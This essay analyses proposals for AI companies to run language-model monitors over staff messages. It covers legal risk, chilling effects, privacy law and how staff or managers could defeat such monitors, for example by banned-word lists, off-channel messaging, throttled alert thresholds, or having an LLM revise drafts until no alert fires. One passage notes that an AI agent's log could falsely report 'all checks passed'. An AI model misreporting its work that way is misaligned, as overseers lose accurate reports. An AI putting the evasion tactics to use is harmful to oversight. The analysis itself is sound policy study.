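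US federal law has no equivalent of SB 53's anonymous channel. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or legal violations, including to their own employer, and would stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

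### Why a lawyer might prefer no record

The same record that prompts an executive to act can also help people who sue the company. In many injury lawsuits, a company that knew about a danger is in a far worse position than one that merely should have known, and it may have to pay punitive damages. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a company not to collect warnings it doesn't intend to act on.

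Valukas found that some General Motors employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. A GM presentation from 2008, which the federal regulator published in 2014, told staff to avoid dozens of words in their reports. It said to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem". Both a senior manager and a monitor trained on plainer language would have had trouble recognizing safety warnings in reports written this way.

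The lawyers' fear is reasonable even when a company handles its alerts well. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 alerts in a year and dismisses 950 for sensible reasons, but one of those dismissals turns out to be wrong. After an accident, the claimants' lawyers will show the jury that dismissal. Hindsight bias will make it look worse to the jurors, who may never hear about the other 949.

Sending an alert to the board can make it easier for shareholders to find. Under Delaware law since 2025, shareholders who have not yet sued have mostly been limited to inspecting formal documents, such as minutes and the materials that directors received for their decisions. At that stage, they usually could not see a concern raised in a chat channel, but they might see it if it were repeated in a board paper. A company could reduce the risk of disclosure by keeping alerts from directors, but then the people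 best able to overrule an executive would not see them.

Sending every alert to the company's lawyers and claiming that it is confidential legal advice gives the company only limited protection. The privilege covers communications made to get legal advice, not the facts in them, and copying a lawyer into an engineering dispute does not make it legal advice. This practice could also keep the alert from the engineers who need it, as happened with the evidence in GM's legal files.

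Having no record is risky too. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, advice from the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler, warns that regulators, claimants' lawyers and insurers will probe whatever a company cannot reconstruct after an incident. Without a monitor, the engineer's original warning would usually still be in the company's archive, but the company would have nothing to show that anybody considered it.

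A company is in the best legal position if it has answered each serious alert promptly and with reasons, and in the worst if it has many alerts that nobody opened. Before the company switches the monitor on, its lawyers should therefore ask how many alerts it can answer properly each week. If it can answer twenty and the software produces a hundred, the lawyers will have a good argument for turning the monitor off.

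## What being monitored does to candour

Some General Motors employees did not take notes because they feared the company's lawyers. Staff who know that a program reads their channels have one more reason not to write down a worry, but the fifth premise of the argument for monitoring is that they would still write candidly. No study seems to have compared what staff wrote about safety before and after their employer began searching their messages for warnings. The nearest evidence comes from call centres, hospital wards, a phone factory and Wikipedia, and only some of it is about people's willingness to raise a problem.

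### How much candour a monitor can afford to lose

A monitor can be worth having even if it makes people somewhat less candid. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company's staff write down 100 safety concerns a year, and that a monitor raises the share that reach someone with authority from 40% to 70%. If staff then wrote down only 57 concerns, about 40 would still reach someone with authority, the same number as without the monitor. If the number of written concerns fell by more than about 43%, fewer would reach anyone with authority than before.

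The break-even fall is 1 − a/b, where a is the share of concerns that get through without the monitor and b is the share that get through with it.

| Get through without a monitor | Get through with one | Break-even fall in written concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 71% |
| 40% | 70% | 43% |
| 60% | 70% | 14% |

A monitor could therefore easily reduce the number of warnings a company receives if its staff already escalate most of their concerns. If they escalate few, the company could lose much more candour and still benefit, though its staff probably trust it less to begin with.

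The calculation overstates the harm from monitoring because some people who stop writing about their concerns will speak instead. If 20% of those unwritten concerns still reach someone with authority, the break-even fall in the middle row rises from 43% to 60%. But the calculation also omits the harm to how colleagues solve problems among themselves. Most problems at a company never need an executive. One person mentions a broken script and another fixes it, which stops happening when people no longer mention such problems.

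It also treats all concerns as equal. Suppose ten of the 100 concerns are grave and 90 are minor, and the monitor reduces the number of minor ones by 10% and grave ones by 60%. The total reaching someone with authority rises from 40 to about 60, which makes the monitor look like a success even though the number of grave ones falls from four to about three.

When messages are monitored, the most serious concerns may well be the first that employees stop writing down. Complaining about a slow test carries no risk for the writer, but someone who suggests that a launch is unsafe may be accusing a senior colleague of a mistake, and the message may one day appear in a lawsuit. Psych Safety, an online guide to research on speaking up, reports that warning about harm makes people more anxious, whereas suggesting an improvement makes them proud.

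Some people, such as Boisjoly at Thiokol and Pierson at Boeing, write grave warnings whatever the consequences. But people that determined usually escalate the problem themselves, so they have the least need for a monitor. Monitoring is most useful when someone is only half sure and mentions a doubt in passing, as the engineer did with the dropped transcripts. However, someone who is half sure also has the least reason to risk raising a doubt on a monitored channel.

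### Stress, performance and trust

Most research on electronic monitoring at work is about whether it makes people work harder or feel worse. Two meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, cover much of it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) used 73 samples with 17,512 people, and *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) used 70 samples. The figures below are correlations with being monitored, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

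| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Feeling that the employer invades one's privacy | 0.34 | |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the firm's resources | | 0.09 |

Most of these effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress. The privacy figure is larger but comes from only four samples, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

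None of these outcomes directly measures candour. The performance results concern productivity, so they provide almost no evidence about whether people would report a flaw in a safety test. Many of the studies also took place in settings unlike an AI company. Siegel and colleagues point out that one laboratory study had undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and that field studies have concentrated on call centres. They also found that laboratory studies probably understate the effects in real jobs.

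Monitoring could reduce candour indirectly by causing stress. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies, links burnout with staying silent and speaking up less, with a correlation of 0.36. But if you treat stress and burnout as the same thing, assume that each step is causal, and multiply 0.36 by the larger stress figure, the indirect effect is only about 0.07. If a monitor silences people, it will probably be mainly because they fear the consequences of speaking up.

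Monitoring's effect on trust gets less attention. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 student workers and found that close monitoring, including recording chats, was associated with lower job satisfaction and less commitment to the employer. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary of the research, cites a 2012 study suggesting that employers who give staff more freedom to manage their own work but also monitor them probably won't gain the trust that the freedom would have brought. This could hurt AI companies, which generally leave researchers to decide for themselves what looks wrong.

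The stated purpose of monitoring appears to matter. Ravid and colleagues found worse attitudes towards work where employers monitored people to judge their performance (−0.20) and perhaps where they gave no reason (−0.27, with a wide margin of error). Where the purpose was safety or administration, attitudes were very slightly better than without monitoring (0.05). This is the most favourable result for the proposal, but it rests on three samples, and the category includes things like police body cameras, which are quite different from a program that reads what employees write to colleagues about their boss's launch plan.

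### After people learned of surveillance

Research on chilling effects comes closer to the question because it measures what people stop reading, searching for or saying once they know someone may be watching. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the agency monitored the internet. Jonathon Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news and found that it fell by roughly 20%. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms and found that Americans afterwards searched a few per cent less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the government.

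Some of the fall in Wikipedia views may reflect fading interest in terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing that April. People can also stop reading about car bombs more easily than they can stop discussing their own work.

In a survey from the same year, PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns against surveillance, asked more than 500 American writers how they had reacted. About a quarter said they had deliberately avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails. Writers who cared about surveillance were probably more likely to answer, and avoiding certain topics is a much milder reaction than avoiding all of them.

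Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants in an online experiment that the government might be monitoring what they did, then asked whether they would comment on a news story. Among those who considered the surveillance justified, the reminder made people less willing to express an opinion they thought most others did not share. An employee who doubts a popular launch is usually in the minority too, and may also agree that the company has good reasons to monitor.

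These results are well below the 43% in the illustration, but they probably understate the effect of monitoring by an employer. Hardly anyone who read about al-Qaeda on Wikipedia was at real risk from the National Security Agency, whereas an employer that reads a message can deny its author a promotion or a job.

### Curtains in a phone factory

The best experiment on how workers respond to observation took place at a mobile phone factory in southern China. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, placed three undergraduates on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. Only three of the factory's managers knew who the students were. The other workers taught them faster ways to do the job but left the suggestion boxes empty. They also taught the students to switch back to the official method whenever a manager came into view. The factory had removed every barrier so that managers could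 see the workers, which also let the workers see managers from far away and pass warnings down the line.

Bernstein then hung curtains around two randomly chosen lines. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains for five months and 28 did not. Output behind the curtains rose from about 216 defect-free devices an hour to 240, while output on the other lines stayed at about 218. The night crews thought the curtains were for the day shift, so they were unlikely to be working harder just because they felt special.

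This result is about productivity in only four crews, so it isn't evidence that privacy makes people report dangers. Workers also hid some rule-breaking, such as cutting the fingertips off their protective gloves. They believed this was harmless, but an employer would want to know about it.

Their reasons for hiding their methods are more relevant. Workers said managers would get angry about a method before understanding it, and that explaining it took more effort than concealing it. One veteran said "we can't make a case for our findings", because managers wanted data that workers did not have. Boisjoly had the same problem before Challenger's launch. An engineer at an AI company might reasonably keep quiet about a half-formed doubt if a vice president could read it before the engineer had time to check it.

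With the curtains closed, engineers could still see each line's output on their computers, and crews opened the curtain and called for help when they had a serious problem. The curtains only stopped managers from watching how workers did each step. This suggests that a company could monitor outcomes, and even expect staff to escalate problems, without much loss of candour, as long as staff can discuss a problem among themselves first. They lose that chance if a program reads the team's channel as they type.

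### Why the better wards had more errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units and expected the better-led ones to have fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, reports that detected errors were instead higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units seemed to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

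To find out why, Edmondson had a second researcher, who didn't know what she had found, observe the units and interview staff. People in some units reported errors because they expected a fair response, while people in others expected humiliation. A nurse in one of the stricter units said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old", Harvard Magazine reports. Edmondson calls the more open climate psychological safety, meaning that team members feel able to admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without being punished.

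Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, such as sicker patients in the better-led units. The study also compared managers, not monitoring systems. It is still relevant to the proposal because the number of recorded errors depends on both how many errors people make and how many they admit to. If a company installs a monitor and alerts fall by half over the next year, its tests may have improved, or its staff may have stopped writing about what is wrong with them.

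A company could partly separate the two by taking problems found some other way, such as through an audit or an incident, and checking what share of them somebody had written about beforehand. If that share was 60% before monitoring began, a 43% fall in candour would reduce it to about 34%. The company would need roughly 30 such problems from each period to distinguish that fall from chance, and far more to detect a small one.

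Later research suggests that a monitor could encourage staff to speak up but also make them hold back. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, argue that silence is more than the absence of speaking up. People speak up more when they think it will have an effect, and hold back more when they feel unsafe. According to Psych Safety, the evidence is a meta-analysis of 162 papers and a study that followed the same employees for six months. Another meta-analysis, *When is silence golden*, comes to a similar conclusion.

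A monitor that carries messages to someone powerful may make staff more confident that their warnings will reach the right person but less confident that it is safe to give them. They might then write more about problems that embarrass nobody and less about a decision by their own director. The monitor would still produce plenty of useful alerts, so managers would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

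### The same access, used to find leakers

Staff also have to consider what else the company could do with a program that reads their messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites a February 2026 report in *The Information* that OpenAI's security team was using such a program to look for leakers. After a news story about the company's internal affairs, the team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The program suggests files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The report relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

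A safety monitor needs almost the same access, and even an honest promise that it will look only for hazards can lapse when a new executive arrives or the press runs an embarrassing story.

A search for leakers can pick out the same messages as a search for safety warnings. Suppose an engineer writes that a safety test is broken, nobody fixes it, and a reporter later publishes the details. A leak search would lead to the engineer's channel and everyone in it, whether or not any of them had spoken to the reporter. Such a search would also find documents like the emails to OpenAI's executives about monitoring of tests, which *The New York Times* described in September. Someone who knows this has a reason not to put a serious warning in writing, even if they don't intend to leak it.

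AI companies also sell products that make it ordinary for software to read workplace conversations. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's @Claude Enters Workplace As A Slack Channel Coworker*, describes a tool that joins a customer's Slack channels and keeps a memory of the conversations. In November 2026 Anthropic added Smart Reports, which gives managers summaries of how a team uses Claude. Anthropic says the system anonymises the sessions, but Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, doubts how well the anonymisation will hold, because outsiders used common language models to identify people in an earlier anonymised dataset from the company.

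Workers may get so used to software in every channel that a safety monitor would change their behaviour very little. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information. But people who build AI systems know how easily a model can recognise a colleague from the wording of a message, so a promise of anonymity may reassure them less than it would most people.

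### Three dismissals in October

Whether staff feel safe also depends on what they think happened to the last people who had a dispute with management. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct by the three, without giving details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

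The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although he was its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni says he heard that he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by people who support AI whistleblowers. Wang says the reason she was given was opening an executive's email. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues say she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and reported within minutes that she had opened the email. They also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to *The Information*.

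Neither side has said that monitoring of staff messages played any part in the dismissals. The dismissals bear on candour because of what colleagues may conclude from them. Korbak and colleagues write that people still at OpenAI are afraid to speak and are "left guessing where the line is". The three have an interest in that claim, and nobody has published a measurement of the fear they describe. OpenAI may also have good evidence that it cannot share without exposing more confidential information. But staff who haven't seen that evidence have to decide whom to believe, and those who believe Wang will conclude that admitting a mistake at once does not protect them.

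OpenAI's staff were fairly outspoken before this. According to the letter, 394 of them had signed Pacing the Frontier, a public petition on slowing the automation of AI development. Those signatories might go on writing frankly under a monitor, but signing a petition with hundreds of others is much safer than sending a lone message about a flaw in your manager's work.

### What the law allows

European law limits such monitoring more tightly than American law. In 2007 a Romanian company read roughly a week of messages that its employee Bogdan Bărbulescu had sent from a work chat account, including some to his fiancée and his brother. It dismissed him for using the account privately. The company had forbidden private use but had not clearly told him in advance that it might read his messages. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six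 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence.

The court said national judges should consider whether the employer gave notice beforehand, how much it read and for how long, what reason it had, whether something less intrusive would have worked, what it did with the results, and what safeguards the employee had. A search of messages about one launch would do fairly well on these points, but a program that reads every private exchange all year would need a much stronger justification.

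The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, also imposes duties directly on companies. An employer can seldom rely on consent, because staff are not really free to refuse. It usually has to show a legitimate interest that employees' rights do not outweigh, assess the risks first, and tell people what it collects and why. It also can't freely reuse data for an incompatible purpose, so a company that gathered messages to find hazards would need a separate legal basis to search them for leakers. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, generally has to agree to such a system. Britain has kept similar data protection rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff in London, Dublin and Zurich, so they could not simply apply an American policy everywhere.

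The EU AI Act classes software as high-risk if its purpose is to monitor and evaluate the performance or behaviour of workers. The employer must then inform workers and their representatives before using it, and assign trained people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. A monitor that reports only hazards might not count as high-risk, but it probably would if managers used its alerts to judge the workers whose messages triggered them.

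Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices. The ban probably wouldn't prevent a program from detecting fear in an email, but it could apply if a company extended the monitor to tone of voice in recorded meetings. The Act makes an exception for safety, which the European Commission interprets narrowly.

In the United States, employers can generally read messages on their own systems. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, and California's privacy law gives employees some rights over data about them. The main federal limit is the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, with or without a union. Employers may not spy on that activity or give the impression of doing so. In 2022 the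 labour board's general counsel proposed a much broader presumption against intrusive monitoring, but her successor withdrew the proposal in 2025.

This protection is poorly suited to safety warnings because it excludes supervisors and covers people's own working conditions, not necessarily the safety of others. In 2004 the labour board ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about dangerous heat in a nursing home, because they had acted for the residents, not themselves. By that reasoning, engineers who complain together that launch deadlines are exhausting them are probably protected, but an engineer who writes that a script is dropping transcripts probably is not. Whistleblower laws may not cover a passing remark either. American law therefore gives a company more reason to keep the monitor away from talk about pay than to protect the person whose warning it picks up.

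### If the company can already read everything

The best reply to all this is that staff already have little privacy to lose. Their employer owns the accounts, lawyers can search them in a lawsuit, and security teams can search them after a leak. Anyone who would censor a message because software might read it already has good reason to censor it. On this view, monitoring would add few new fears, and the access would at least serve a purpose that staff care about.

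This argument is partly right, so the fair comparison is with the searches companies already run, not with a workplace where nobody looks. But it underestimates how much people rely on being ignored. Many internet users must have suspected before 2013 that governments could see what they read, yet some still changed their habits when they learned it was happening. Employees who know the company could read their messages may likewise write differently once they know it will read them the same day.

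Disclosed, narrow monitoring might nevertheless earn more trust than hidden searches. Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored more openly and less invasively. If a company publishes its definition of a warning, names the channels it reads and reports what happened to the alerts, staff can check its claims. Promoting an employee whose flagged message delayed a launch would probably do more for candour than any written policy.

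A disclosed safety monitor replaces hidden searches only if the company stops those searches or puts them under separate rules. If the security team keeps searching the same messages for leakers, employees will mainly take the announcement of the monitor as a reminder that the company reads their messages.

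## How staff and managers could defeat the monitor

An engineer may be less candid and keep a worry out of the team channel for fear of the consequences. A manager may also game the monitor by telling the team to discuss failed tests only by phone, so that no alert appears before a launch. Both keep warnings out of the channel, but the remedies conflict, because the threat of punishment may stop the manager but will make the engineer more afraid.

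The sixth premise of the argument for monitoring is that neither staff nor managers would defeat the system. In the best-documented precedents for such evasion, people at a carmaker, several banks and Google wanted to keep something from a court, a regulator or their own compliance department.

### Sixty-nine words to avoid

The 2008 General Motors presentation telling engineers to avoid words such as "defect" listed 69 words and phrases, according to The Hill's *GM to staff*. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included plain words such as "safety" and "serious", according to CNN Money (2014). Other entries were "dangerous", "failure", "catastrophic", "Challenger" and "Titanic". The slides are public because the US road-safety regulator attached them to its settlement with GM over the ignition switch (NHTSA, *Consent Order*, 2014).

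GM had a good reason for some of this. It wanted engineers to replace "failed" with what they had measured, such as a visible crack 25 mm long. Another of its model phrases, "Ignited, flame grew to 100mm in 15 sec", is a better report than "terrifying". A language model would almost certainly recognise that it describes a fire, although a filter that searched for alarming words would miss it.

But GM was also protecting itself. It warned engineers that the word "defect" could amount to a legal admission, according to the Washington Examiner's *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*. It had reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company vehicles, and judged that 34% contained inappropriate language, such as opinions. One comment it listed as unhelpful came from a driver whose family now refused to ride in the vehicle.

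A monitor needs opinions like that to rank warnings by seriousness. Under GM's rules, the engineer who found the dropped transcripts might have written, "The scoring script excludes transcripts above the length limit." That is accurate, but it leaves out the engineer's view that the launch document claims too much. A monitor that could open both the script and the document might detect the overstatement, but one that read only messages would probably classify the sentence as routine.

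NHTSA made GM promise to disavow such guidance in its training, and that promise outlasts the three-year term of most of the order.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google gave its staff similar advice. In 2008 its top lawyer, Kent Walker, warned employees against putting frank ideas into documents that opponents might use against the company in court. In the same memo he announced that Google would keep certain chats for less time, according to *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* by Ben Edelman, an economist and longstanding critic of Google.

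Google kept deleting staff chats after 24 hours even when it knew of an antitrust investigation. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail. He declined to punish Google for the deletions because the government had proved its case without the missing chats (Above the Law, *Maybe Don't Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject to Lit Hold Is a Good Idea*, 2024). In a separate case about Google's app store, Judge James Donato let jurors infer that the deleted chats would have hurt the company.

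Mehta was also not surprised that the case lacked blatantly anticompetitive messages. This is some evidence that rules about what staff write change what a later reader can find, though a company that had behaved better would also have left few such messages.

A safety monitor that reads messages as they arrive could catch warnings before a 24-hour deletion rule erases them. But if the monitor waits a day before raising an alert, to give staff time to fix the problem, the reviewer would find an empty thread unless the monitor had kept a copy.

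### Copying in a lawyer

A monitor would probably skip legal files, so anyone with something to hide could simply add a lawyer to the thread and label it a request for legal advice.

The US Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google* (2022) alleged that Google had repeatedly told employees to shield important business messages by copying in lawyers. The training programme was called "Communicate with Care". The lawyers often did not reply, according to a passage from the motion that Gruber (2022) reproduces from the news site Ars Technica. Google (2022) answered that a lawyer might have many reasons not to reply, and that courts have to judge each message separately.

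Google was right that a lawyer's failure to reply to an email doesn't by itself prove that the privilege label was misused. But Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports that Judge Donato later called the company's use of the label a "frankly astonishing abuse", and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as privileged only to show that they were confidential.

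A company could detect some misuse of the legal-advice label without reading the protected messages. If a team labels 2% of its threads as legal advice in most months and 20% in the month before a launch, someone in the legal department should find out why.

### Taking the conversation elsewhere

The simplest way to avoid a monitor is to use a channel it cannot read. American financial firms must keep and supervise their staff's business messages, so banks show what happens when people have strong reasons to stay on the record but don't want to.

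In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged 16 firms whose employees had routinely discussed business in text messages on their own phones. The firms admitted this and agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion. After the firms collected messages from the phones of a sample of staff, the SEC (2022) found that supervisors and senior executives had done it too. The derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), announced $711 million in penalties on the same day. One trader at Bank of America had written that colleagues used WhatsApp constantly but would "delete convos regularly". A manager there told traders to delete messages and use the encrypted app Signal, even during the CFTC's investigation.

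Some of this messaging was surely for convenience, since clients use WhatsApp too. But CFTC commissioner Goldsmith Romero (2022), who had voted for the penalties, insisted in *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable* that it was not just occasional texting, and that senior executives had directed some of it to hide discussions of trading. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the traffic was deliberate evasion.

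The penalties grew large and then shrank. The CFTC fined 22 institutions a total of $1.124 billion between December 2021 and early 2024. The SEC brought 95 cases from its 2022 fiscal year onwards, with $2.3 billion in penalties. Under new leadership, the SEC (2026) has since called those cases a misallocation of resources and said they identified no direct harm to investors. In September 2025 the CFTC settled with three banks for $500,000 each, according to Banking Dive. It had earlier fined several larger banks $75 million each.

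The rule still stands. Choe and Patrone (2026) report in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* that a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a claim based on it. The SEC planned to propose in October 2026 clarifying or dropping the test for which messages firms must keep, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). SIFMA, the industry's trade association, asks the SEC in *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices* to exempt trivial messages such as emojis.

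An AI company would have much less power over its staff's phones than these regulators had. No comparable rule requires engineers to keep every message about a safety test, and demanding to see their personal phones would make them much less candid. But most engineers have less to hide than a trader who is breaking the law. The serious risk is that a manager moves a whole team's discussion to Signal, because then anyone who wanted to leave a record would have to defy their boss.

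### Changing the settings

Managers can also defeat a monitor by limiting its alerts, even if nobody changes what they write. Until 2014, U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, limited the number of alerts from its software for detecting money laundering. It based the limit on how many staff it had, not on how risky the transactions were, and acknowledged this in its own documents as early as 2005.

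The bank knew what it was missing because it had tested some of the transactions that fell just outside the limit. It regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them to the authorities, and once as many as 80%. The employees responsible asked for more staff and lower thresholds. Instead, the bank stopped the testing and hid the limit from its regulator. One employee kept any mention of staffing limits out of the minutes of a meeting. In 2018 the bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). When the bank re-examined six months of transactions, it got 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports.

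Matching the number of alerts to the number of staff can be justified, since tired reviewers miss real warnings. But U.S. Bank got rid of the test after its own staff had given it evidence that it was missing far too much.

Narrowing the definition of a warning is harder to catch. An AI company might tell its monitor to ignore "known issues" to avoid repeated alerts about the same bug, but the monitor then would not flag any problem that managers have accepted. NASA's booster managers did much the same, probably in good faith, when they did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly. If the monitor ignores problems that somebody has fixed, a team could also exploit that rule by replying "should be fine now" to each warning.

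Managers can also close alerts in bulk. Rabobank's American subsidiary, which pleaded guilty in 2018 to obstructing its regulator, kept a "verified list" of customers. Staff did not have to investigate alerts about anyone on it, even if the customer's transactions had changed dramatically. An AI company could do the same by marking every alert about one test suite as reviewed.

### Writing to set off the alarm

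Staff can overload a monitor as well as avoid it. An employee who fears blame for a future failure might add "flagging this as a possible safety risk" to every other message.

Banks behave this way towards the authorities because a regulator may punish them for failing to report a suspicious customer but seldom for reporting an innocent one. People in the industry call it defensive filing. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model that higher fines for missed reports can leave the authorities knowing less, because the serious cases no longer stand out.

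Self-protection can produce useful reports when people have to describe something specific. Pilots, for example, can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, so they have a selfish reason to admit real mistakes.

Other people will want to use the monitor to win an argument. Staff in British hospitals have complained that colleagues use incident reports to threaten one another. A researcher who thinks another team's launch is premature could likewise learn which phrases get a message sent to the head of safety. If 1% of the 3,000 staff in the earlier example each wrote one such message a week, reviewers who had been reading 18 alerts a day would get six more a day. That increase is tolerable, and some of the six would be right. The company should judge these warnings by their evidence, since punishing people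 for false alarms would soon discourage sincere warnings.

### When the alert count becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A low alert count may be a reasonable sign of safety until a director's bonus depends on it. The director can then lower the count by repairing faulty tests, but it is much easier to ask staff to phone instead of writing.

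Other measures have the same weakness. If the people who run the monitor are judged on its precision, they can raise the threshold until it flags only obvious warnings. Reviewers who have to close alerts quickly can accept the first explanation they hear, as Société Générale's staff did with Kerviel. This can happen even without a formal target, if the board sees a chart of alerts by team and asks the team with the most alerts about it.

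Suppose a team gets 12 alerts in the spring and four in the summer. Its tests may have improved, or its staff may have become less candid in their messages. To find out which, auditors can check 50 randomly chosen tests from each season and look for earlier messages about any flaws they find.

| | Spring | Summer, if the tests improved | Summer, if people stopped writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 12 | 4 | 4 |
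| Flawed tests among the 50 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Flaws that somebody had already written about | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Both summers have the same number of alerts but different numbers of flawed tests. The auditors would also have to rule out two more ordinary explanations, a change to the monitor and chance. They can check for a change to the monitor by running the spring version on the summer's messages. As for chance, 16 alerts would split at least this unevenly between the two seasons about 8% of the time even if nothing had changed, so the company should wait for another season or combine alerts from several teams before it draws a conclusion.

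If people have stopped writing, the auditors can't tell from the audit whether they are frightened or gaming the monitor. A sudden rise in threads that end with "call me" or have a lawyer copied in would suggest gaming, particularly if it began the week a new manager arrived. The auditors could also ask staff privately.

### Messages that software drafts

GM had to train its engineers to avoid certain words. A company whose staff draft messages with AI could change everyone's wording within hours by adding one line to the drafting tool's instructions. The tool might also soften warnings without anyone intending it. If an engineer asks it to make "we're missing a third of the long runs, this is bad" sound more professional, it may produce a sentence about an opportunity to improve coverage.

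Someone who wants to avoid an alert can also paste a draft into a language model, ask whether a safety monitor would flag it, and revise it until the answer is no. The same tools could cause false alarms by adding a routine line about safety to harmless messages. A company could keep the original drafts and compare them with what people sent, but that would be as intrusive as reading the email that Rocha never sent at NASA.

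As AI agents do more of the work, they also write more of the record. If an agent ran the misuse tests, its log might show how many transcripts the script dropped, and software could check every line without reading anyone's conversations. But the engineer who noticed the low count might no longer be looking at it, so the monitor would have no human doubts to find. The people who set up the agent also decide what it logs, and a summary that reads "all checks passed" can leave out as much as NASA's ten-minute launch reviews did. An agent's account of its own work may also be wrong, so a monitor should compare it with the raw record of commands and results.

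### How much protection the costs and traces give

Gaming the monitor has drawbacks for the people doing it. A team that discusses its tests only by phone has no searchable record of those discussions, so colleagues who missed a call can repeat old mistakes. Most schemes also require several people to coordinate, which can leave evidence. The Bank of America trader referred to the deletions in writing, and at U.S. Bank, the head of anti-money-laundering described the programme to another manager as "smoke and mirrors".

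However, those traces came to light late, and only because outsiders with legal powers looked for them. GM's word list stayed private for six years. U.S. Bank limited its alerts for about nine years or longer, although an examiner from its regulator had repeatedly warned it against such limits. Google wrote its memo in 2008, and the antitrust lawsuits that made it important began in 2020. Companies that hid their methods better are missing from this list, so the typical delay may be longer. An AI company about to launch a product would have little to fear from an investigation six years later.

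A language model is better than older filters at catching warnings that people have put in milder words. It can recognise a description of a fire that doesn't use the word "fire", and it can connect a bland note about excluded transcripts with the document that depends on them. But it cannot help with conversations it cannot read, and even if it correctly identifies a warning, nobody will see it if a manager has set the threshold too high.

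Managers are a bigger threat to the sixth premise than engineers. An engineer with a sincere worry has little reason to trick a system that might bring it to someone's attention, and doing so would hide only that engineer's messages. A manager under pressure to launch has a strong reason to defeat the monitor, and can silence alerts about a whole department by changing one setting. If the people responsible for a launch can also edit the definition, the threshold or the list of known issues, the monitor will be least reliable in the week before the launch.

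## Designs that keep the signal and limit the surveillance

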